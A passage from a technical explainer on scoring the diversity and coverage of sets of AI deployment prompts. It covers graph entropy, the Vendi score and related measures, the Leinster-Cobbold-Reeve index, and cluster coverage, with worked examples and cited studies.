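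PLDiv led by at most about 0.03, and Ba and colleagues chose this subset after seeing the first result, so the lead is weak evidence that PLDiv is the better measure. The analysis does suggest that repetition lowers people's judgments of diversity more directly than it lowers PLDiv scores. A tester who uses PLDiv should therefore report the number of copies separately.

In another experiment, Ba and colleagues took 400 instructions from a public dataset for training chatbots and replaced up to 75% of them with close neighbors of the rest. PLDiv fell from 115.5 to 92.7 and tracked the share of original instructions that remained more closely than the other measures did. The replacements had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the instructions they resembled, compared with 0.1 for random instructions of the same category. The experiment shows that PLDiv responds to related instructions,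 but these are much less alike than the near-duplicates in collections of deployment instructions.

### Graph entropy

Graph entropy measures how evenly each prompt's distances to the others are distributed. The tester first divides each distance by the total of that prompt's distances, which gives shares that add up to 1:

$$f_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k} d_{ik}}$$

The score is the entropy of these shares, added up over all prompts:

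$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij} \ln f_{ij}$$

A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. In set A, each prompt has five equal nonzero distances, so its entropy is ln 5 and the total for the ten prompts is 16.1. In set B, each prompt has nine equal nonzero distances, so the total is 10 ln 9, or 22.0, which is the highest possible score for ten prompts.

Because the formula uses shares, the size of the distances cancels out. Graph entropy is high when prompts are equally far apart, whether that distance is large or small. If set B's prompts were 0.004 apart instead of 0.4, they would be nearly identical, but the set would still have a graph entropy of 22.0 and outrank set A.

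Distances between real embeddings tend to be fairly even, which leaves graph entropy little room to change. When Su and colleagues mixed three other sources into their 1,000 lines of news text, the mean pairwise distance rose from 0.812 to 0.952. Graph entropy went from 6,898.4 to 6,902.2, with a slight drop along the way, and its maximum for 1,000 texts is about 6,906.8. Small differences can still rank sets correctly, and graph entropy did best overall in Su and colleagues' benchmark. But a tester cannot interpret a difference of four points without knowing how much the score varies between random samples of the same material.

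The total also grows with each added prompt, even if that prompt is a copy. Copying one prompt raises set B's score from 22.0 to 25.1, a larger increase than the outlier causes. Comparisons therefore need sets of equal size, preferably with exact copies already removed.

### Computing cost

A tester can compute all these measures from the full table of distances, which takes about *n*²*d* operations to build for *n* prompts whose embeddings have *d* numbers each. The mean cosine distance takes only about *nd* operations, because the tester can average the embeddings directly. For a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, the amount of computation hardly matters.

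In Su and colleagues' tests, the spanning-tree measure ran out of memory at 100,000 items on a machine with 200 gigabytes. Ba and colleagues avoid the full table of pairwise distances by linking each item only to its 20 nearest neighbors before building the tree. With 40,000 image embeddings, this took 10 to 70 seconds, depending on the distance used, and using 100 neighbors instead gave the same score to three decimal places.

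### Axioms for diversity measures

The examples so far rely on a sense of which set should win. Mironov and Prokhorenkova turned such intuitions into three axioms, or required properties, for sets of a fixed size:

- Monotonicity: if some distances increase and none decrease, the score must increase.
- Uniqueness: a set must score higher with a new, distinct item than with a copy of an existing item in its place.
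- Continuity: a very small change in the distances must not make the score jump.

None of the 14 existing measures examined satisfies all three properties. The smallest distance and the nearest-neighbor distance fail monotonicity because most distances can increase without affecting them. The spanning tree, which was not among the 14, also fails monotonicity because increasing the distance between two prompts that the tree doesn't connect directly has no effect on it. Graph entropy, also not among the 14, fails because it ignores the overall scale of the distances.

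Mean pairwise distance satisfies monotonicity and continuity but fails uniqueness. Suppose a tester replaces one of set A's five bank-helper prompts with a prompt for a coding agent that works on banking software. If the new prompt's embedding lies exactly halfway between the embeddings of the two existing texts, its distance from each is 0.225. The set now has three distinct prompts instead of two, but its mean pairwise distance falls from 0.444 to 0.401.

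The same replacement lowers the spanning-tree length from 0.8 to 0.45 and PLDiv from 0.16 to 0.025. The new prompt lies between existing ones, so two short links replace one long link. PLDiv falls proportionally more because it squares the link lengths. Adding an exact copy of a prompt changes neither measure, but adding a prompt that fills a gap can lower both. Maximizing either one is therefore a poor way to choose prompts that cover a whole space, including its middle.

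According to *Selecting a Maximum Solow-Polasky Diversity Subset in General Metric Spaces Is NP-hard* (2026), Solow and Polasky discussed a related requirement in older work on biodiversity. This requirement, "monotonicity in varieties", is that adding a genuinely new species should increase diversity. Adding the halfway prompt to set A without removing anything lowers the tree length and PLDiv by the same amounts as before, so both measures fail this requirement too.

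Counting distinct texts violates continuity. If a tester changes a different comma in each of set A's ten prompts, the number of distinct texts jumps from two to ten, even though the embeddings barely change.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but computing either one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast enough for large sets in general. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a faster alternative for points with straight-line distances. They place a bump of volume 1 over each point and measure the volume that the bumps cover together. A copy's bump coincides with the original's and adds nothing, while a new point always adds some volume. For two points at distance *r*, the score is

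$$1 + \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 4\sigma^2}}$$

The tester chooses *σ*, which sets how far apart two points must be to count as clearly different. As *σ* gets smaller, set A's score approaches 2 and set B's approaches 10. For high-dimensional embeddings, a randomized method estimates the score in time proportional to the number of points, but the axioms hold only for the exact score. Ban and colleagues tested the measure on small constructed examples and image embeddings, so its usefulness for prompts is unknown.

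Satisfying the axioms does not make a score relevant to a test, because the axioms take the encoder's distances as given.

### Outliers and meaningless texts

One prompt far from the rest can raise several of these scores. Adding the outlier to set B raises the mean distance by 27%, the tree length by 28% and PLDiv by 69%. An ordinary eleventh prompt, 0.4 from the others, would leave the mean distance unchanged and add 0.04 to PLDiv, compared with 0.25 for the outlier.

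An outlier may be valuable, such as the only coding agent in a set of customer service bots. It may also be an error page saved by mistake or a string of random characters. The formulas use only distances, so they cannot distinguish a useful prompt from meaningless text that the encoder places equally far from the other prompts.

Measures based on wording have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) found that such measures gave overly high scores even to randomly generated sentences. Measures based on content agreed better with a language model's ratings of diversity. That is a reason to prefer embeddings over word counts, but a distance-based score still does not check whether each text is usable.

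Ba and colleagues simulated 200 points in a single cluster, then replaced between 20 and 100 of them with scattered points. PLDiv rose steadily, which they take as evidence that it handles unbalanced data well. The rise would be correct if the scattered points were rare but genuine deployment instructions, but if they were corrupted files, a worse test set would get a higher score.

A tester can look for such cases by removing each prompt in turn and recomputing the score. In set B with the outlier, removing the outlier lowers the mean distance from 0.509 to 0.400, while removing any other prompt raises it to 0.520. The tester can then start by reading the prompts whose removal lowers the score most.

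This check can miss outliers that come in pairs. If the set contains two copies of the outlier, removing either one leaves the tree length at 4.6, because the long link still connects the other copy to the rest. The tester can find such pairs by also cutting the longest links in the spanning tree and reading the prompts in any small group that separates from the rest.

The tester can also check the score by adding a meaningless text, such as random characters about as long as a typical prompt. If this raises the score more than a genuine new prompt does, a high score could come from corrupted texts, and the tester needs to read the flagged prompts before relying on it. The tester should remove broken texts, but can keep a genuine outlier and report the score with and without it.

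## The Vendi score and other effective counts

The Vendi score is an effective number, like the effective number of species in ecology. A set of ten prompts with a score of 4 is as diverse as four prompts that have nothing in common. This makes the score easier to interpret than a spanning-tree length of 3.6 or a graph entropy of 22.0, which mean little by themselves.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) adapted the idea from ecologists, who compute the entropy of each species' share of a community and raise *e* to that power. Prompts aren't already sorted into categories, so the Vendi score replaces the shares with numbers computed from the similarities between prompts.

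### Calculating the score

The tester first builds the similarity matrix *K*, a table with one row and one column for each of the *n* prompts. Each entry is the similarity between two prompts, which for embeddings is usually the cosine similarity. Every prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the diagonal contains only ones. The tester then divides every entry by *n*.

The next step is to find the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers produces a new list. For certain lists, the new list is the old one multiplied by a single number, called an eigenvalue. The matrix *K*/*n* has *n* eigenvalues, some of which may be equal.

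These eigenvalues can be treated as species' shares. They add up to 1 because the eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which here consists of *n* entries of 1/*n*. They are also never negative if the similarity function is positive semidefinite. Cosine similarity always is, but similarities from another source, such as ratings by a language model, may not be.

The Vendi score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues *λ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *λ<sub>n</sub>*:

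$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

An eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum. If all the prompts are identical, every entry of *K*/*n* is 1/*n*. One eigenvalue is then 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If every pair of different prompts has a similarity of 0, the only nonzero entries of *K*/*n* are the diagonal ones, which are all 1/*n*. All *n* eigenvalues are then 1/*n*, so the entropy is ln *n* and the score is *n*.

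Set A has five copies of a bank helper's instructions and five copies of a coding agent's, with a similarity of 0.2 between the two texts. Multiplying *K* by a list of ten ones gives 5 + 5 × 0.2 = 6 in every position, so 6 is an eigenvalue of *K*. A list with 1 for each bank helper and −1 for each coding agent gives the eigenvalue 5 − 5 × 0.2 = 4. The other eight are 0 because the set has only two distinct texts. Dividing by ten gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is

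$$\exp(-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 1.96$$

Set B has ten different prompts with a similarity of 0.6 between any two. A list of ones gives 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4. A list with 1 for one prompt, −1 for another and 0 for the rest gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and nine independent lists share this eigenvalue. After division by ten, the eigenvalues are 0.64 and nine of 0.04, so the score is

$$\exp(-0.64 \ln 0.64 - 9 \times 0.04 \ln 0.04) = 4.24$$

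The Vendi score therefore ranks set B well above set A, the reverse of the ranking by mean pairwise distance.

Friedman and Dieng found the same disagreement in samples of 2,500 molecules from each of eight generative models. The sample from a hidden Markov model had an average dissimilarity of 0.871, among the highest, with the others between 0.856 and 0.874. Its Vendi score was only 250.9, while the others scored between 475 and 537. The sample contained groups of identical or nearly identical molecules, like the copies in set A.

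The Vendi score also detects when features always occur together. Suppose four deployment instructions can differ in industry (bank or school) and policy (refuse or answer doubtful requests). The similarity of two instructions is the fraction of these two features they share. One set has all four combinations, and another has two banks that refuse and two schools that answer. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.83 for the first and 2.00 for the second. The first set is the better test because in the second, a tester can't tell whether industry or policy caused a difference in behavior.

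The score still depends only on pairwise similarities, so it cannot distinguish van Dam's two sets of instructions, which have the same pairwise overlap but different numbers of rules.

### Why ten different prompts score only 4.24

Each embedding in set B is the sum of a part that all ten prompts share and a part unique to its own prompt. The shared part accounts for the similarity of 0.6 between any two prompts and for most of the large eigenvalue of 0.64. The score would reach 10 only if the shared part were zero.

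The score summarizes the similarities among the prompts, and a tester shouldn't use it to decide how many to keep. The ten prompts score 4.24, but four of them couldn't replace all ten. Any four score only 2.56, because they also share the common part.

The encoder affects how similar prompts appear, and therefore their Vendi score. If every pair in a set of ten prompts were separated by the average distance that Gao and colleagues measured for each encoder, the set would have a Vendi score of 2.4 with e5-large, 6.5 with bge-large and 8.8 with all-mpnet.

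A similarity function based on wording can produce the opposite problem, a high diversity score for texts that describe the same thing. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions that different people wrote for the same picture, using overlap in word sequences as the similarity. The average score was 4.88 out of 5.

Some testers subtract the average embedding from every embedding to remove the shared part. This raises set B's score to 9 but lowers set A's to 1, because set A's two embeddings now point in exactly opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. The eigenvalues are then 1 and 0, the same as for identical texts. Cosine similarity can therefore give a misleading Vendi score when many similarities are strongly negative.

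### Gaussian kernels and bandwidth

A function that assigns similarities in this way is called a kernel. The main alternative to cosine similarity is the Gaussian kernel, which reduces similarity more sharply as distance grows. For embeddings of length 1, it is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x,y)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *d* is the cosine distance. The tester chooses the bandwidth *σ*, which sets how far apart two prompts must be to count as different.

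| Kernel | Vendi score, set A | Vendi score, set B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.96 | 4.24 |
| Gaussian, *σ* = 2 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Gaussian, *σ* = 1 | 1.80 | 3.53 |
| Gaussian, *σ* = 0.5 | 2.00 | 8.78 |
| Gaussian, *σ* = 0.2 | 2.00 | 10.00 |

Every set scores close to 1 when the bandwidth is wide, because all prompts look alike, and the score approaches the number of distinct texts as the bandwidth narrows. A narrow bandwidth suits sets A and B but would be a poor choice for a real collection, because it counts lightly edited versions of the same prompt as separate prompts. At *σ* = 0.05, two such versions at a distance of 0.01 have a similarity of only 0.02.

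With a Gaussian kernel, the Vendi score also increases when prompts fill gaps. With cosine similarity, replacing one of set A's bank helpers with a prompt halfway between the two existing texts lowers the score from 1.96 to 1.91, just as it lowers the mean pairwise distance, because the new embedding is a combination of the two existing ones and adds no new direction. With a Gaussian kernel at *σ* = 0.5, the same replacement raises the score from 2.00 to 2.40.

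No bandwidth is correct for every purpose. Nguyen, Couch and colleagues (2025), in *Which Similarity-Sensitive Entropy (Sentropy)?*, suggest checking whether the score is close to 1 or *n*. If it is, the tester can try other bandwidths and choose one near the middle of the range where the score changes. Every set in a comparison needs the same bandwidth. If the tester sets each set's bandwidth to its own median distance, a tightly packed set can score as high as a widely spread one.

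### Rare and common kinds of prompt

The standard Vendi score gives each kind of prompt weight in proportion to how common it is. In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng add a parameter *q*, the order, that changes this weighting:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_{i} \lambda_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The sum covers only the nonzero eigenvalues. As the order *q* approaches 1, the score approaches the standard Vendi score. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) gives the order-0 score as the number of nonzero eigenvalues and the order-2 score as one divided by the sum of their squares. At infinite order, the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. For a given set, the score stays the same or falls as the order rises.

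Suppose a set of 100 deployment instructions contains 90 copies of one for a bank helper, 9 copies of one for a tutor and a single one for a coding agent. If the three kinds have no similarity to each other, the nonzero eigenvalues are their shares of the set, 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Order | Score | Score without the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.36 |
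| 2 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Infinite | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Removing the only coding agent lowers the score by 29% at order 0.1, but only 5% at order 1 and 2% at order 2. A low order therefore makes sense when a missing kind would be a serious problem, for example when only one instruction in the set lets the model run commands. A high order is better for checking whether one kind dominates.

Very low orders work this well only if prompts of the same kind are almost identical. Pasarkar and Dieng tested this on simulations of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, which takes one of its shapes only about 1% of the time. They removed every sample with that shape and recomputed the scores. The scores at orders 0.5 and 1 changed substantially, while those at very low and very high orders hardly changed. The very low orders were already counting the many small variations within the other shapes, so removing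 one shape made little difference to their scores.

Deployment instructions also vary within each kind. Set B scores 9.35 out of 10 at order 0.1, which leaves little room for the score to rise when a new kind appears. A tester concerned about rare kinds could reasonably use the order 0.5 score alongside the standard one. The tester can check the order 0.5 score by removing a known rare kind and seeing whether the score falls noticeably.

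For image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates. The second recommendation is less convincing for prompts. Across 40 image generators, they found that high infinite-order scores coincided with signs of copying from the training data, and concluded that high-scoring models produce many duplicates. But a large group of copies raises the largest eigenvalue, which lowers the score. In set B, the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects what all the prompts share, so adding a copy lowers the infinite-order score by only 0.5%, compared with 1.7% at order 1. Listing the pairs with a distance near zero finds duplicates more directly.

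The order can even change which set scores higher. Set B scores higher at orders up to 3, but set A does from order 4 onward. A plot of the score against the order, which Leinster calls a diversity profile, shows such reversals. If one set's curve is higher throughout, the choice of order doesn't affect the ranking.

### Dependence on the number of prompts

Larger sets tend to score higher even when their prompts are no more different from each other. Ten prompts that are all 0.4 apart score 4.24, and a hundred prompts at the same spacing score 12.1. Dividing by the number of prompts doesn't fix this, because the smaller set then scores higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.12.

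A fair comparison requires sets of equal size. If one collection has 400 prompts and another has 150, the tester can draw many random subsets of 150 from the larger one and average their scores. The tester needs to draw each subset without replacement, because drawing a prompt twice adds a duplicate.

The same problem affects the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling with replacement. Ten draws from set B would include only about 6.5 different prompts on average. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of websites built with AI tools, avoided the bootstrap for this reason. It reports an order-2 score of 12.0 for 73 sites. Repeatedly drawing 66 of the sites without replacement gave a range of 11.0 to 12.8. A jackknife, which leaves out one site at a time and extrapolates, gave a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0, more than three times as wide. A tester therefore needs to name the method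 along with the interval.

This uncertainty matters when the prompts are a sample from something larger, such as a program that can generate any number of them. It doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to describe a fixed set of 500 prompts, because the score for that set is exact.

Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that the number of samples needed before the score stops rising depends on the kernel. With cosine similarity, the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, and the sample size needed grows in proportion to that number. For 768-dimensional image embeddings, the score had almost settled at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, the score has no such limit and was still rising considerably at 20,000 images. They saw the same pattern in paragraphs GPT-4 had written about 100 countries.

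Their remedy is the truncated Vendi score. The tester keeps only the *t* largest eigenvalues and divides the total of the discarded ones equally among those kept:

$$\lambda_i^{\text{trunc}} = \lambda_i + \frac{1}{t}\left(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{t} \lambda_j\right)$$

The score is then the exponential of the entropy of these *t* values. The sample size needed is proportional to *t* for any kernel. With *t* = 10,000, the truncated score settled shortly after 10,000 samples.

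Truncation changes what the score measures, however. The truncated score can't exceed *t*, and keeping five eigenvalues lowers set B's score from 4.24 to 2.92. Truncated scores are comparable only if they use the same *t*. For a few hundred prompts, a *t* as large as 10,000 has no effect, so comparing subsets of equal size is simpler.

Ospanov and Farnia also proved that scores of order 2 and above converge for every kernel, but the guarantee is loose. If a sample of 500 prompts has an order-2 score of 12, the guarantee implies only that the true value is above about 1.7, with 95% confidence. With 20,000 prompts, the 95% confidence range is still 7.5 to 22. In their experiments, the order-2 score nearly stopped changing with fewer than 10,000 samples, much sooner than the guarantee implies.

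### Computing cost

Finding the eigenvalues of an *n*-by-*n* matrix takes about *n*³ operations. With cosine similarity, the tester can get the same nonzero eigenvalues from a smaller *d*-by-*d* matrix, where *d* is the number of values in each embedding. This takes about *d*²*n* operations. Either method is fast for 500 prompts, but for 100,000 prompts and embeddings of 384 values, the smaller matrix reduces the work from about 10<sup>15</sup> operations to 1.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>.

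This shortcut doesn't work with a Gaussian kernel. Testers can instead approximate the full calculation with the Nyström method, which uses a sample of the matrix's columns, or with random Fourier features, which replace the kernel with a finite set of random waves. Ospanov and Farnia showed that both methods estimate the truncated score, so testers should report the number of columns or waves they used, just as they would report *t*.

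### Rényi kernel entropy, log-determinant and DCScore

Several other measures use the same similarity matrix. The *emb-diversity* tool by Su and colleagues computes the Vendi score and the three others described here. The table shows their values for sets A and B, for set B with one prompt duplicated, and for set B with an added outlier that has no similarity to the rest.

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Set B plus a copy | Set B plus an outlier |
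|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, order 1 | 1.96 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 5.04 |
| Vendi score, order 2 | 1.92 | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.79 |
| Log-determinant | −107.3 | −6.4 | −19.5 | −6.4 |
| DCScore, *τ* = 1 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| DCScore, *τ* = 0.1 | 2.00 | 8.58 | 8.53 | 9.58 |

Rényi kernel entropy, usually at order 2, is the logarithm of the order-2 Vendi score. It requires no eigenvalues, because the sum of their squares equals the average squared similarity over all *n*² entries of the matrix:

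$$\text{RKE} = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^2\right)$$

Set B's similarity matrix has ten entries of 1 and ninety of 0.6, so the average square is 0.424 and the order-2 Vendi score is 1/0.424, or 2.36. Su and colleagues report the logarithm of this score, while Ospanov and Farnia use the name RKE for the score itself. Set B's RKE could therefore be either 0.86 or 2.36.

The log-determinant, also called geometric diversity, treats the embeddings as the edges of a many-dimensional box. The determinant of *K* is the square of the box's volume, which shrinks as the embeddings become more alike. One duplicate flattens the box completely and makes the determinant zero, so Su and colleagues add a tiny number to the diagonal:

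$$\text{LDD} = \ln \det(K + \epsilon I), \quad \epsilon = 10^{-6}$$

Here *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each duplicate then lowers the score by about 13 points, which explains set A's score of −107.3. The exact penalty depends on *ε*. When there are more prompts than numbers in each embedding, the determinant is zero even without duplicates. For example, 500 prompts with embeddings of 384 numbers give at least 116 zero eigenvalues, and each adds −13.8 to the score.

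Adding a prompt almost never raises the log-determinant. An ordinary eleventh prompt, at a distance of 0.4 from the others, lowers set B's score from −6.4 to −7.2, and even the outlier leaves it unchanged. A tester can use the measure to choose between sets of the same size, but not to tell whether adding a prompt makes a set more diverse.

DCScore treats diversity as a matching problem. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, which introduced it, makes each text its own category and asks how reliably a classifier could assign each text to the right one. In the notation of *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), the score is the trace, or diagonal sum, of a matrix of probabilities:

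$$\text{DCScore} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

A DCScore can't be interpreted without its temperature *τ*, which sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the score, much like the bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel. At *τ* = 1, DCScore barely separates sets A and B, while at *τ* = 0.1 it gives 2.00 and 8.58. Su and colleagues describe its range as 1 for identical texts to *n* for distinct ones, but it approaches *n* only at low temperatures. At *τ* = 1, ten prompts with no similarity to each other score only 2.32.

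### The Leinster-Cobbold-Reeve index

Ecologists had an effective number that accounts for similarity before the Vendi score existed. The Leinster-Cobbold-Reeve index, or LCR, starts from how ordinary each item is, meaning its average similarity to the whole set, including itself. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) derives it from the Hill numbers by replacing the assumption that different species have nothing in common with a table of similarities. For *n* equally weighted prompts, the order-1 index is

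$$D_1 = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln r_i\right), \quad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

In set A, every prompt's average similarity is 0.6, so the index is 1/0.6, or 1.67. In set B, the average is 0.64 and the index is 1.56. LCR therefore ranks set A above set B, the opposite of the Vendi score's ranking.

The reversal is easiest to explain at order 2, where LCR is one divided by the average similarity. For sets of equal size, this gives the same ranking as mean pairwise distance, so it also favors two distant groups of copies. The order-2 Vendi score is one divided by the average *squared* similarity. Squaring reduces a similarity of 0.6 to 0.36 but leaves a copy's similarity at 1, so copies count more heavily. LCR also gives 2.00 for both sets of four instructions about banks and schools, because it doesn't detect that industry and policy always occur together in one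 of them.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the Vendi score is at least as high as LCR at every order from 0 upward when all similarities are between 0 and 1. They compared the two at order 1 on 22 image datasets and 31 tabular datasets. For 10,000 images of handwritten digits, LCR gave 12.5 and the Vendi score gave 95.9. LCR was much closer to both the number of digits shown, which is ten, and the number of groups found by a clustering program, which was six.

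That is weak evidence that LCR is more accurate, because both scores depend on how quickly similarity falls with distance. Nguyen and colleagues could move either score anywhere from 1 to the number of items by changing that rate. The two scores agreed almost perfectly at both extremes and differed most in between. The researchers also reduced each image to a point in two dimensions before computing similarities, which tends to pull similar images into tight groups.

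Sets A and B show the same dependence on scale. With a Gaussian kernel at *σ* = 0.5, LCR is 1.92 for set A and 3.55 for set B, the same ranking as the Vendi score. For embeddings of length 1, DCScore equals the order-0 LCR index with a Gaussian kernel whose *σ*² equals *τ*, so it has the same sensitivity to scale.

Nguyen and colleagues, who also develop software for LCR, recommend LCR as the default. They would use the Vendi score mainly when it makes sense to treat each item as a mixture of more basic components. Deployment instructions arguably fit that description, since many combine a persona, a set of tools and a policy. The Vendi score is also the safer choice with unscaled cosine similarities because it penalizes copies more.

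LCR takes about *n*² operations instead of the Vendi score's *n*³, and it accepts similarity tables that aren't positive semidefinite, such as ratings from people or language models. It can also split a collection's diversity into diversity within groups and diversity between them. A tester with prompts from 62 vendors could use this to check whether the variety comes mostly from differences between vendors or from the range of products each vendor offers.

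## Cluster coverage and coverage of a reference set

The Vendi score and the distance-based measures use only the test prompts, so they cannot show which kinds of deployment instruction are missing. A tester can find such gaps by comparing the test prompts with a reference set.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 reference prompts but can run only 40 test prompts. The reference prompts form eight clusters, and the tester has named each one after reading a sample of its prompts.

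| Cluster | Reference prompts | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 300 | 14 |
| Coding agents | 250 | 10 |
| Writing assistants | 160 | 6 |
| School tutors | 120 | 5 |
| Search assistants | 90 | 3 |
| Travel planners | 50 | 2 |
| Legal intake | 18 | 0 |
| Crisis-support services | 12 | 0 |

The test prompts reach six of the eight clusters, so coverage by cluster is 75%. The two missed clusters contain only 30 reference prompts, so coverage by share of reference prompts is 97%.

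### Calculating cluster coverage

The tester prepares the test and reference prompts in the same way and embeds them with the same encoder. A clustering algorithm sorts the reference prompts into clusters with similar embeddings. One common algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centers and assigns each prompt to the nearest one. It moves each center to the average of its prompts and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The tester assigns each test prompt to the cluster with the nearest center and counts the clusters that contain at least one test prompt.

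The test prompts should not be used to form the clusters. If they are, each test set produces its own clusters, and the scores of two test sets are not comparable.

The count doesn't show how evenly the test prompts are divided. For that, the tester can compute the entropy of the shares, where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of test prompts in cluster *c*:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

In the example, the entropy is 1.60, about the same as for an even split among five clusters. Dividing by ln 8, the highest possible value for eight clusters, gives a score of 0.77. A score of 1 would require five test prompts in every cluster, including crisis support. A test set with the same proportions as the reference set would score 0.84, so 1 is the wrong target for a representative sample.

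Su and colleagues list this calculation as partition entropy. A tester can also form the clusters from the test prompts, but the entropy then measures only the balance of the set, not its coverage.

K-means assigns every test prompt to a cluster, even if the prompt resembles nothing in the reference set. *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems* (Broestl, Struever and colleagues, 2025) measures how well test questions cover the documents that a question-answering system searches. In one of its scores, a question covers a cluster only if it lies within a threshold distance of the cluster's center. Useful thresholds in the paper ranged from 0.15 to 0.8, so a tester needs to choose the threshold by reading prompts on either side of it.

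A single test prompt also gives little evidence about a whole cluster. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Averages*, examined three benchmarks for search systems, covering medicine, finance and science. In these benchmarks, 51%, 61% and 89% of the clusters had at least one test query, but only 11%, 38% and 48% of the documents were in clusters with at least five. Requiring at least five test prompts per cluster would lower the 97% in the example to 83%. The search assistants have only three test prompts and the travel planners only two, so the 140 reference prompts in those two clusters would no longer count as covered.

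### When each percentage misleads

The 75% figure weights every cluster equally. If the two missed clusters contained broken files or products nobody uses any more, 75% would understate how good the test set is. The figure also changes when an algorithm divides the same prompts differently. If it splits customer service into five clusters and the test prompts reach all of them, coverage rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, without any new tests, while the share of reference prompts covered stays at 97%.

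The 97% figure weights every reference prompt equally, which is a poor assumption when one of the missed clusters is crisis-support services, where failures may be the most harmful. Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations under the six tested kinds of instruction and in 50% under the two untested kinds. If each reference prompt accounts for the same number of conversations, the overall failure rate is about 2.5%, and three-fifths of failures come from the 3% of prompts that the test missed.

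Random selection does not prevent such gaps. A random sample of 40 from these 1,000 prompts would contain no crisis-support prompt 61% of the time. A tester who considers a cluster important has to add prompts from it deliberately.

Large clusters can also receive too few tests. In the medical benchmark, Klearman and colleagues found 26 clusters that together held 17.3% of the documents but received 1.1% of the queries. A cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and one query, so a count of clusters with at least one query would include it. Comparing each cluster's share of the reference set with its share of the tests reveals such gaps.

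### How the clustering changes the result

The number of clusters limits the score. With one cluster, any test set has 100% coverage, but with 80 clusters, 40 test prompts can reach at most half of them. A coverage percentage therefore has little meaning without the number of clusters.

The number of clusters also determines which gaps are visible. When Klearman and colleagues set their algorithm to divide the medical documents more finely, the number of clusters grew from 155 to 669. One cluster on statistical modeling split into survival analysis, meta-analysis and significance testing, and later into narrower topics. In the example, a coarser clustering might merge crisis support with customer service and legal intake with writing assistants. Coverage would then be 100%, although the model would still be untested in crisis support and legal intake.

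K-means is prone to such mergers. It places centers to reduce the total squared distance between prompts and their centers, and giving 12 prompts their own center usually reduces that total less than splitting a group of 300.

HDBSCAN, another algorithm, finds dense groups and determines the number of clusters itself. It labels isolated items as noise instead of assigning them to a cluster. If it treated both small groups in the example as noise, the test prompts would reach all six remaining clusters. *CIM-Embed* (2026), which uses HDBSCAN to group product data, counts the noise as one cluster and separately reports the share of items in real clusters. A tester should likewise state how noise affects the count and how many reference prompts are labeled as noise.

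The rule for assigning items to clusters can change the measured coverage even when the clusters stay the same. Klearman and colleagues report 182 untouched clusters in the medical benchmark in one place and 42 in another, probably because they matched queries to clusters by the queries' terms for the first count and by the documents that answer the queries for the second.

Some testers reduce the embeddings to two dimensions before grouping them. For bin entropy, Su and colleagues use UMAP to place the texts on a flat map, divide the map into a five-by-five grid, and compute the entropy of the proportions of texts in each square. The map is easy to inspect, but groups that are far apart in 384 dimensions can overlap in two. If the grid extends to the outermost points, one outlier can stretch it and push the other prompts into fewer squares.

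UMAP and k-means both involve random choices, so different random seeds can give different scores. Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable but doesn't show that it is stable. To check stability, a tester can repeat the clustering with 50 seeds and several numbers of clusters, and then on random subsets of the reference set. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

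It is also useful to record how often each reference prompt falls in a cluster without a test prompt. If the crisis-support prompts are in such a cluster in 45 of 50 runs, the gap is probably real. If a different group of prompts is affected in each run, the gaps mostly come from where the algorithm drew the cluster boundaries.

### Nearest-neighbor coverage

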